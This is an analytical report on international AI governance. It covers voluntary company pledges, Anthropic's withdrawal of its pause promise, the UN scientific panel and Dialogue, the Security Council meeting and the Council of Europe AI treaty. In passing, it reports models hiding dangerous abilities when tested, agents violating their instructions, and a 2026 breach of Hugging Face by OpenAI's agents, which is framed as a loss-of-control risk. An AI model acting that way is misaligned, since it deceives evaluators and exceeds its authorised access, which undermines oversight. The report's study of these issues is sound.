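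The scoring was also generous in places, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The vague wording of the pledges left the researchers little choice, but readers can infer little about a company's overall privacy record from a point for "advancing privacy".

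The study's main limitation is that it cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledge. All sixteen reported on their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway, since customers want to know what a product can do. The seven companies in the first group averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, much of the difference reflects how easy the pledge was for each group to make. The six top scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety frameworks. The forum may have helped them to comply, but they are also among the largest and best-staffed AI developers in the world.

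### Thresholds in the Seoul commitments

The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 were a more international group. They included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China, as well as the main American developers. Their central promise was that each would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which took place in February 2025.

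The idea came from the companies. Anthropic had published such a policy in September 2023, and others followed. At Seoul, governments adopted the companies' own standard, turning the practice of a few developers into an expectation for all sixteen.

A framework must contain thresholds for intolerable risk. The strongest commitment is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep risks below its thresholds, according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. On its face, this is a promise to stop development as well as release.

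The company makes nearly every decision that leads to such a stop. Suppose a developer worries that its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer writes the threshold, perhaps "significant help to a person with basic scientific training". It picks the tests, and its own staff interpret a borderline result. If the model is over the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions, and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue. Under the Seoul text, trusted outsiders, including the company's home government, should have some input into the thresholds "as appropriate", but none of them can overrule the company.

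This arrangement made sense in 2024 because the companies had the models and most of the people who knew how to test them, and no government had a threshold to offer. The companies also agreed that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced shared government thresholds, but these never appeared, so the companies' thresholds were still the only ones.

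The companies also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. In those cases they should still share more with their home government, again "as appropriate". An official who suspects that a company has misjudged its own threshold can therefore ask for the test results but cannot require the company to provide them.

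### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The promise to publish a document by a certain date is the easiest of these to check. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The nonprofit AI evaluator METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed four additional signatories, for a total of twenty, and twelve companies with a published framework as of June 2026. The twelve include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

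METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the remaining eight companies as of December 2025. 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but had published no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. So ten of the sixteen original signatories had clearly kept the promise ten months after the deadline. The others faced no penalty, because the commitments do not provide for one.

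The quality of the frameworks is harder to judge. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against criteria that draw on risk management in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

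These scores are not directly comparable with those in the White House study, where Anthropic received 80%. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company could show that it had taken a promised step, whereas SaferAI assessed how close the company's plan came to the standards of much older industries. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since aviation regulators have had decades of accidents to learn from. More damagingly, they find that many commitments are too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. A company can meet the Seoul deadline with a framework this vague without limiting itself much.

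The scores date from December 2025, and at least one company has changed its framework substantially since then. In a broader assessment from 2026, Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI and considers the laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design among them. He includes them because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

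In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. This pledge was the part of the policy that most clearly could have cost the company money. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its planned safety work, and Risk Reports on its models.

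The reason for the change was competition. On this view, a developer that stops while its rivals continue loses revenue, researchers and influence over how others behave. The public becomes little safer, because a company that took fewer precautions may reach the same dangerous capability only a few months later. The argument weakens as one company's lead over the others grows, which is why the size of the lead matters to the new policy.

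The obvious objection is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. A company with a comfortable lead can stop for a while without losing much, but a company in a close race can't, and it is also under the most pressure to cut corners. The revised policy keeps the possibility of a pause for when Anthropic has a significant lead, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it does. Anthropic already had rivals when it published the first version in September 2023. It may have underestimated how close the race would become, but an outsider who relied on the original promise bore the consequences of that mistake.

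The revision also made Anthropic a weaker example for other companies. Its framework had received SaferAI's highest score two months earlier. If the company with the best-rated framework will not promise to stop unilaterally, its competitors have less reason to make that promise.

A company that knows it would not keep a promise does less harm by withdrawing it publicly than by breaking it quietly during a crisis. The new condition may be a more accurate guide to what Anthropic would do. Because the change was public, governments that had counted on a pause also learned before any emergency that they would have to arrange one themselves.

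The revision seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. It allows Anthropic to continue developing a model with inadequate safeguards if a rival is close, while the signatories promised not to develop such a model at all. But they also agreed that their approaches to the commitments "may evolve in the future", provided they explain the changes publicly. This applies to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the promise to stop. Anthropic can therefore argue that it followed the agreed procedure, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether it is right.

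METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them from version 3.0 onwards. Frequent revision has advantages when the technology changes this quickly. But each new version also changes the standard by which outsiders are supposed to judge the company, and the company alone decides when to issue one. This matters more now that some laws, such as California's law on frontier AI, rely on published frameworks.

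Anthropic still supports slowing down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that frontier development should slow, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The two positions are compatible if Amodei thinks a slowdown is useful only when competitors join it. In that case, a voluntary pledge by one company is the wrong instrument, because the company needs its rivals or a government to act as well.

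### The G7 code and the OECD questionnaire

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large democratic economies, ran the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023. On 30 October, its leaders issued eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The law-firm tracker HLC (2023) describes the principles as a blueprint for developers, deployers and users of AI.

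The code covers much of the same ground as the White House commitments. Its eleven actions include managing risks, reporting publicly, protecting data, working on technical standards and maintaining security, including the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues point out that companies did not sign up to the code in the way they had signed some national commitments. Governments wrote and recommended it, so at first there was no list of companies that had promised to follow it.

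In February 2025 the OECD added a reporting framework for the code, a questionnaire in which organisations describe in their own words how they identify and evaluate risks, secure their systems, inform the public, assign responsibility internally and mark AI-generated content. It also covers their safety research and their work for wider human benefit. The OECD publishes the answers online. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NTT.

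The OECD does not audit the answers. It has no right to see a company's test results or interview its staff, and a company that does not answer breaks no rule. Readers need other evidence to tell whether a described procedure exists or whether employees follow it.

Still, the questionnaire fills one of the gaps in the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report periodically, in a standard form, on what they have done about each promise, and a shared set of questions comes close to that. A journalist can compare two companies' answers and ask why one described its security at length and the other wrote two lines. Company websites are a poor substitute because firms often remove old documents or bury them several pages deep. Anthropic has a page that matches its actions to its commitments, including the G7 code, but a reader would need a similar page from every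 company to compare them.

The same researchers also recommend that outsiders be able to verify what companies report, but the questionnaire does little to help with this. In the White House study, the researchers gave Salesforce no point for its claim to reward outsiders who find flaws, because the company did not specify that its AI systems were covered. Meta counted its public documents as sharing information with others. The researchers could question both claims by comparing them with the wording of the commitments, but they would have struggled to detect a false description of an internal procedure.

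### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge is the ten Dumfries House Principles. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland, and on 4 December he hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch the principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, ran confidential talks between the two events. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants.

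Several principles state values, such as that AI should serve people and the environment, share its benefits and burdens fairly, and be "safe, honest and transparent by design". The text also describes prudence at the frontier as common sense, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Other principles are more specific, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). They reserve for humans any decision to kill, convict or deny someone care or liberty, and call for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems. The National quotes the principle that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A court could apply that principle if a legislature put it into law, but an injured person cannot currently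 base a claim on it.

Accounts differ on whether the companies signed. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls them signatories and says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Freedom Bunker reports that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none formally signed. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement describes them only as contributors. The difference matters little in practice, because the principles include no deadlines or requests for reports, and the foundation says they are not meant "to prescribe a regulatory system".

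The principles leave even less to check than the Seoul commitments, which at least required each company to publish a document by a known date. The White House accord of September 2026 is closer to the Seoul model, since it also gave companies specific tasks. The principles may be more useful as a guide to what the industry would accept from governments. If developers accept that red lines need international agreement, they will find it awkward to argue later that each company should set its own.

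Their starting positions differed. Freedom Bunker reports that at the September meeting Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that each company was responsible for deploying AI safely, and opposed a coordinated pause. Days later he said in an interview that laboratories unable to make their models safe should be shut down. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, praised the initiative for looking beyond regulation to the values people want to live by, though a company could share all of those values and still oppose almost any specific law.

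### How far reputation can carry a pledge

Defenders of voluntary pledges usually expect reputation, rather than a court, to enforce them. A company that breaks a public promise disappoints its customers, investors and staff, and may invite stricter regulation. Guzman and Meyer make a similar argument about soft law between states. Reputation can change what a company does only if people can tell when it has broken a promise, and if the reaction of some of those people would hurt the company.

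The Seoul frameworks are the best evidence for the argument. Only a few developers had a published policy before the summit, and twelve companies had one two years later. Some would have written one anyway, and the prospect of European and American rules gave companies another reason to do so. But a clear promise with a public deadline probably led them to publish sooner. It also gave outsiders something to criticise, and SaferAI could not have scored the companies' plans if they had stayed internal.

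Reputation was much less effective at producing good frameworks. A newspaper can easily report that a company has no framework, but few readers will study whether a threshold is precise enough to stop a release. Companies therefore get most of the credit for publishing any framework at all, and little more for publishing a strict one. A strict text may even hurt a company, because critics can tell when the company breaks it. Anthropic, for example, attracted attention for withdrawing a clear promise that many of its competitors had never made.

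The poor results on security fit this explanation, since outsiders cannot see who has access to a company's model weights. But they are not strong evidence for it, because a study that relies on public documents will give low scores for work that companies have reasons to hide, however well they do it.

Public rankings can make reputational pressure on companies more effective. Wang and colleagues cite research on a 2018 index that scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. The researcher interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information, which helps them apply pressure. The research does not show how often companies gave in, which would take a comparison over several years to measure. The White House study covers only one point in time, the end of 2024.

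Bad publicity also puts more pressure on a company that sells to the general public in Europe and America than on one that mainly serves a government or a domestic market. This may help to explain why the signatories without a framework in December 2025 included the Technology Innovation Institute and several Chinese developers. It does not explain why Mistral, a prominent French company, missed the deadline for a summit held in Paris. Mistral was one of the ten companies that signed the Paris Call in November 2026.

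## The United Nations advisory body, scientific panel and Global Dialogue

Most governments had no part in the Washington and Seoul pledges or the G7's code, but all 193 member states have a seat at the United Nations. Since 2023 the UN has set up an advisory body, a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI, none of which has authority over companies.

### The advisory body's seven recommendations

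António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, created the High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023 for one year. Its 39 members included technology executives, officials and academics from countries such as the United States, Russia and Japan, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, was one of the two co-chairs, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was a member. Frontier developers therefore took part in the UN's planning from the beginning, although they held only a few seats.

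The advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It made seven recommendations, none of them binding on companies: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training officials and researchers, a global fund for countries that lack computing power, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

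The members considered an international agency for AI but did not recommend creating one yet. In their view, states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Waiting was reasonable because inspectors need a standard to inspect against, and in 2024 governments had not agreed on thresholds or tests. An agency with enforcement powers would also have needed a treaty, which takes years to negotiate and which the United States could refuse to join. But the members did not define how serious the risks would have to become, so governments on either side can cite the report to support their position.

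World leaders took up the panel and the dialogue in the same month, in the Global Digital Compact. The fund has moved more slowly. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in July 2026 that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

### The limits in the 2025 resolution

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through a resolution adopted without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out the limits of both mandates.

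| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 experts, serving for three years in a personal capacity | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders", which includes companies |
| Task | Synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share lessons |
| Output | One summary report a year, and thematic briefs when the panel sees a need | A summary by two co-chairs |
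| Main limit | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | At most two days a year |
| Excluded subject | Military AI | Military AI |

The most important limit for frontier developers is that the panel works only from "existing research". It can read what others have published, but it has no mandate to run its own tests and no right under the resolution to see a company's logs or an unreleased model. Because its reports must be non-prescriptive, it can't recommend a rule such as a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The exclusion of military AI also leaves a large gap, since a military user such as an army and a civilian one such as a bank can use the same model. Guterres said in Geneva that AI "does not respect that line".

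The resolution allows no more than two panel members of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees. A company's staff may serve, but they can hold no more than two of the 40 seats. The General Assembly also encouraged voluntary contributions from states, foundations and the private sector to fund the panel, on condition that the contributions are public.

Governments will negotiate a shared text for the first time in connection with the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027. The co-chairs are to hold consultations on "common understandings" about priorities, and these understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact and further discussions. The resolution does not commit states to turn them into rules.

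### A report built on public evidence

More than 2,600 candidates answered an open call for the panel, according to IT-Online. Guterres proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members chose two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize. At least two members work for large AI companies. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* names Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft.

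The panel's members first met in March. After one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report mainly warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

Part of the problem is measurement. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, and many tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and may then hide dangerous abilities. Methods for assessing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are underdeveloped. The panel found no scientific guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions, and growing evidence that some agents violate theirs.

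The panel also reported that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models. Apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. The panel concluded that without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, confidence in a model's safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill. Companies also set the risk thresholds at which they hold back a model, and no outsider verifies those thresholds.

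This leaves policymakers with what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. If they act now, they have little science to guide them, but by the time they have solid evidence it may be too late to intervene. The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from legislation to companies' own codes, and found little evidence about whether they work in practice. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments is a rare attempt to find out.

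The panel worked under the limits it described. It drew on published research, statistics and companies' own documents, and its account of preparing the report lists meetings but no requests to companies for data. For its finding about goodwill, it cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired. The panel also describes a tool that reads a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty. Outsiders can use it on a closed model only if someone gives them deep access to the model, which the panel cannot do.

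This reliance on companies' evidence drew criticism within a week. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel calls developers' self-assessment a weakness but bases many of its claims about capabilities on evidence from developers or people close to them. They reasonably ask the panel to explain how it corrects for this, though the panel could not have replaced that evidence with its own.

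The report therefore contains little about frontier models that specialists did not already know, but it may be more useful to diplomats. The members come from every region and include Americans, Chinese and Russians. A negotiator who argues that nobody independent checks the companies' thresholds can now cite a text that experts from all three countries broadly support, even if no member endorses every point in it.

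### The Geneva Dialogue

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador chaired the event. Tammsaar said it brought together more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries, Donmez reports. Organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

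Tammsaar told UN News, in an interview that allAfrica carried, that developing countries fear they may never catch up if AI leaves them behind. Their governments may need computing power and skilled staff more urgently than control over how a company in California tests its models. A forum that gives every state an equal voice may therefore spend little of its two days on frontier developers.

The General Assembly's resolution provides only for a summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs, not a treaty or even a declaration, and no government has to approve the summary or act on it. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants called in broad terms for adaptive governance, a smaller digital divide, protection of human rights and a shift from abstract ethics to implementation.

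Individual speakers made the more specific requests to companies. Guterres called for an AI Child Safety Pledge and urged governments and companies to tackle sexual deepfakes. He pointed out that medicines and toys are tested before they reach a child. Manufacturers do that testing under legal duties, so his comparison supports a law better than a pledge. Baerbock told governments and companies to start protecting children without waiting for all 193 states to agree on a framework. At another UN event that week, she called such an agreement "almost impossible", according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

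Companies had a larger role in the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched in Geneva the same week. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* lists Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among its members. The commission is supposed to widen access to AI and build trust in it, not to regulate. Stokel-Walker reports that civil-society groups and academics have no seats. Sonia Livingstone, a member of the scientific panel, signed an open letter objecting to their exclusion.

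One practical reason to include executives is that their companies own much of the computing power that poorer countries need. But McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the UN's push to spread AI quickly deepens dependence on the few companies whose power worries the panel. That dependence could also weaken regulation, because a health minister whose hospitals run on one company's models has a reason to oppose a fine that might make the company leave.

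### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

The Security Council, unlike the other UN bodies that have discussed AI, can bind all member states. It can order sanctions and other measures against a threat to peace, unless one of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, vetoes them. The Council held meetings on AI in 2023 and 2024, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, and met again on 23 September 2026.

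Two days before that meeting, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, on the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It also suggested that a local failure could spread across borders, so AI safety may now concern the shared security of states, not only how companies run themselves. The panel produced the brief about ten weeks after the breach, which is quick for a UN body, but its mandate gave it no way to demand OpenAI's records.

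Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and that governments accountable to the public should help shape them. According to The Straits Times, an OpenAI executive had said beforehand that Altman would ask for benchmarks to measure AI capabilities and companies' safeguards.

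Dario Amodei of Anthropic made more detailed requests, asking states to outlaw AI-assisted work on biological weapons, agree on how to test models, strengthen evaluation and verification, and create international channels for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). If states made such reporting compulsory, Anthropic would have to disclose its own serious incidents.

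Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, used his speech to defend open-source AI. Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026) quotes him as saying that his company had been attacked by AI but had also defended itself "with AI". His speech shows that AI companies do not all want the same rules. A duty that suits a developer of closed models could be impossible to meet for a company that hosts models anyone can download.

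At the same meeting, the United States, the executives' home country, rejected the idea of a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wanted governments to develop their own expertise and to limit international cooperation to sharing best practices. Britain and France argued that company self-regulation was not enough, and China called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms.

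The Council could not have adopted a binding rule over United States opposition. Hürriyet Daily News's account mentions no resolution or joint statement. Governments made more progress outside the UN. The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington that week, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

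The Security Council gave the executives a chance to make their case publicly to the governments whose agreement they would need, and Amodei's requests were specific enough for others to hold him to them. One could argue that the executives risked nothing by asking for rules there, because their own government was certain to block them. The companies' positions on bills in Washington and California are better evidence of what they want, because legislators there can bind them without waiting for other states.

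### The dispute over conflicts of interest

On 25 September the British newspaper Byline Times alleged that the scientific panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. According to the headline of the article, Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026), the UN acknowledged "conflicts".

The UN had already set out its general defence of the panel before the article appeared. According to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told the members at their first meeting that they served independently of any government, company or institution, and that conflict-of-interest safeguards would help keep their advice impartial. The members stated in the July report that they had full discretion over its content.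 Each had also promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. These statements address outside control, but not the worry that a member might go easy on a funder without being told to.

A conflict of interest does not prove bias. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the developers or taken research money from their backers, and a panel that excluded all of them would know less. The usual solution is to publish each member's interests and keep members out of decisions that affect those interests. The 2025 resolution requires candidates to disclose all conflicts and to keep doing so as members, but it does not require the UN to publish the disclosures.

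In July, Tucker and colleagues had already criticised the panel for publishing no individual declarations of interests. The report names its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions. The critics stressed that this was not evidence of capture and they did not doubt the members' integrity. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the advisory body that recommended the panel. They cited the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of its experts' interests. A similar database would let readers check the Byline Times allegations.

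The panel's publications show little sign of leniency towards the developers. The July report questions their tests and thresholds, and the September brief covers an embarrassing failure at OpenAI. Funding or employment could still influence which subjects the panel chooses. Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel gives more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, a focus that matches the research interests of some prominent members. They also argue that the panel does not explain how it ranked its topics.

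Salvaggio (2026) criticises the panel's definition of AI in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", whereas the UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who set the objectives. The wording could matter if a legislature copied it, because a legal duty has to fall on a person or a company. The panel does acknowledge the developers' role elsewhere in its report, where it explains that private firms make decisions about safeguards and releases internally.

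### How far the climate comparison goes

Ignorance may not have been the main obstacle to action, although Guterres said "We can no longer say we did not know" when the panel launched its report, according to UN News (2026). The American government opposes global rules even though it can consult many of the world's leading AI experts, and the developers know more about their models than the panel does. Another report changes little if the people with power over frontier developers already had the information and chose not to act.

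Supporters of the panel respond by citing the history of climate policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the UN's climate convention two years later. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific panels can help bring about collective action when they balance credibility with political legitimacy. The IPCC probably made negotiations easier by giving states a common account of the problem, but it could not make them accept the costs of solving it, and global emissions continued to rise for decades.

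The comparison is weaker on evidence. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, whereas much of the evidence about frontier models is on the developers' servers. Another difference is that governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which can soften the text but makes it awkward for them to dispute it later. The AI panel's findings need no UN approval, so they are protected from political editing, but governments have not committed themselves to any of them.

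*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) offers aviation as another precedent. Finlay, who leads the Partnership on AI, credits ICAO with replacing differing national rules and contributing to a sharp fall in accident rates. But ICAO's standards work because national authorities enforce them, so aviation supports the case for binding rules more than the case for a scientific panel on its own.

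The case for giving every state a seat is stronger. The scientific panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions on AI governance. The Dialogue lets these countries compare problems and find allies, and the panel's reports give them evidence they could not afford to collect. A country like Chile could use this evidence to write a better law for companies that sell AI there, though the law would be no easier to enforce.

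Finlay also suggests linking the panel with the international network of safety institutes. Some of these institutes test models before release, and with their results the panel could rely less on companies' published claims. Developers would have to agree to share those results, or governments would have to require it. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's mandate during the session that begins in September 2027. It could then give the panel a right to request such evidence, or decide not to continue it.

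## The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

The Paris Call, the company pledges and the UN's reports are not legally binding, but a treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. More than two years later, the convention is still not in force, and a state could join it without imposing any new legal duty on frontier developers.

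### What states must do

The Council of Europe's treaty (2024) aims to make activities throughout the lifecycle of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its duties fall on states, which must usually "adopt or maintain" measures. The word "maintain" allows a state that already has laws on discrimination and privacy to argue that it has nothing to change. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) supports this reading, although it is not an authoritative interpretation. Under the report, existing laws and even non-binding guidance can count as measures, and the treaty creates no new human rights.

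| Subject | What each state must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 8) | Ensure "adequate" transparency and oversight | The state decides what is adequate |
| Reliability (Article 12) | Promote reliable systems, possibly through quality and security requirements | Only "as appropriate" |
| Remedies (Article 14) | Provide remedies for human rights violations, with records and a way to complain | Remedies only where the state's international obligations already require them |
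| Risk management (Article 16) | Identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks; test systems before first use | Testing only "where appropriate" |
| Oversight (Article 26) | Set up an independent body with the "necessary powers" | The body oversees the obligations only as the state has given effect to them |

These duties are most useful to someone refused a loan or welfare payment by an automated system, who could use the records to contest the decision and complain to an authority. They offer less to the victim of a cyberattack carried out with a frontier model, who has no decision to contest and may not know which model the attacker used.

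The treaty is strictest about governments' own use of AI. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. If a frontier developer ran a benefits system under contract to a ministry, the state would have to make sure the system complied.

### The option for private companies

For all other private activity, Article 3 requires each party to "address risks and impacts" and to declare how it will do so. A party can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". The explanatory report says that this duty is binding and that acknowledging a risk is not enough, but also that a party need not pass new legislation and may rely on "administrative and voluntary measures". A government could therefore try to carry out a binding treaty through company pledges like those made at the White House in 2023.

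The Dutch government's treaty database lists declarations by three signatories on how they will deal with private companies (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, and the EU will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures but did not specify any, so other governments cannot tell from its declaration what Ukrainian companies will have to do. A party can change its declaration at any time.

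### Who asked for the option

The clause was a compromise, mainly between the United States and the European Commission. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) finds from interviews that the two dominated the negotiations. American officials wanted the treaty to cover only governments' use of AI. They did not want to get ahead of domestic policy, since Congress had not decided how to regulate companies and the Biden administration could act only within existing law. Canada, Japan and Britain also pressed for flexibility on the private sector. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, adds that the United States might have left the talks without the option.

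The American explanation is credible, since a president who promised new duties for companies would have needed Congress to create them. But any government without an AI law could make the same argument, and a strict treaty would change the most in those countries.

The EU could give way because its AI Act would apply to companies in Europe whatever the treaty required. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many member states, including Germany, France and Spain, preferred wide participation to an ambitious text with few parties. People in countries without such a law lost more from the concession than people in the EU, who lost very little.

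Civil-society groups objected throughout. Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and ECNL warned that the treaty would become a declaration of principles if it lacked enforceable rights. According to the explanatory report, 68 civil-society and industry representatives took part as observers, but Javadi writes that non-governmental organisations were kept out of the drafting committee at the request of the United States. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, welcomed the finished draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

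There is less evidence about what companies wanted. A consultation in 2021, before the formal negotiations, had more than 200 participants. Hoxtell reports that a minority, particularly from the private sector and technical communities, feared rigid rules would stifle innovation or fall behind the technology. Some respondents thought voluntary self-regulation could complement binding rules or replace them. The final option fits that view, but Hoxtell and Javadi both attribute it to governments, which had their own reasons to want it.

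### Security, research and frontier models

The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. According to the explanatory report, the national security exemption covers private firms as well as state agencies. A developer's work for an intelligence service could therefore be exempt even if the treaty applied to the civilian version of the same model.

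The exemption for research matters more to frontier developers. The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most training runs and laboratory evaluations would be exempt, though the treaty would probably cover a test in which an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers. The treaty does not define "made available", so it is less clear whether it covers a model that a company's staff use every day but customers cannot buy. According to the explanatory report, once a company releases a system, its design and development should comply too, but by then it is too late to stop a dangerous training run.

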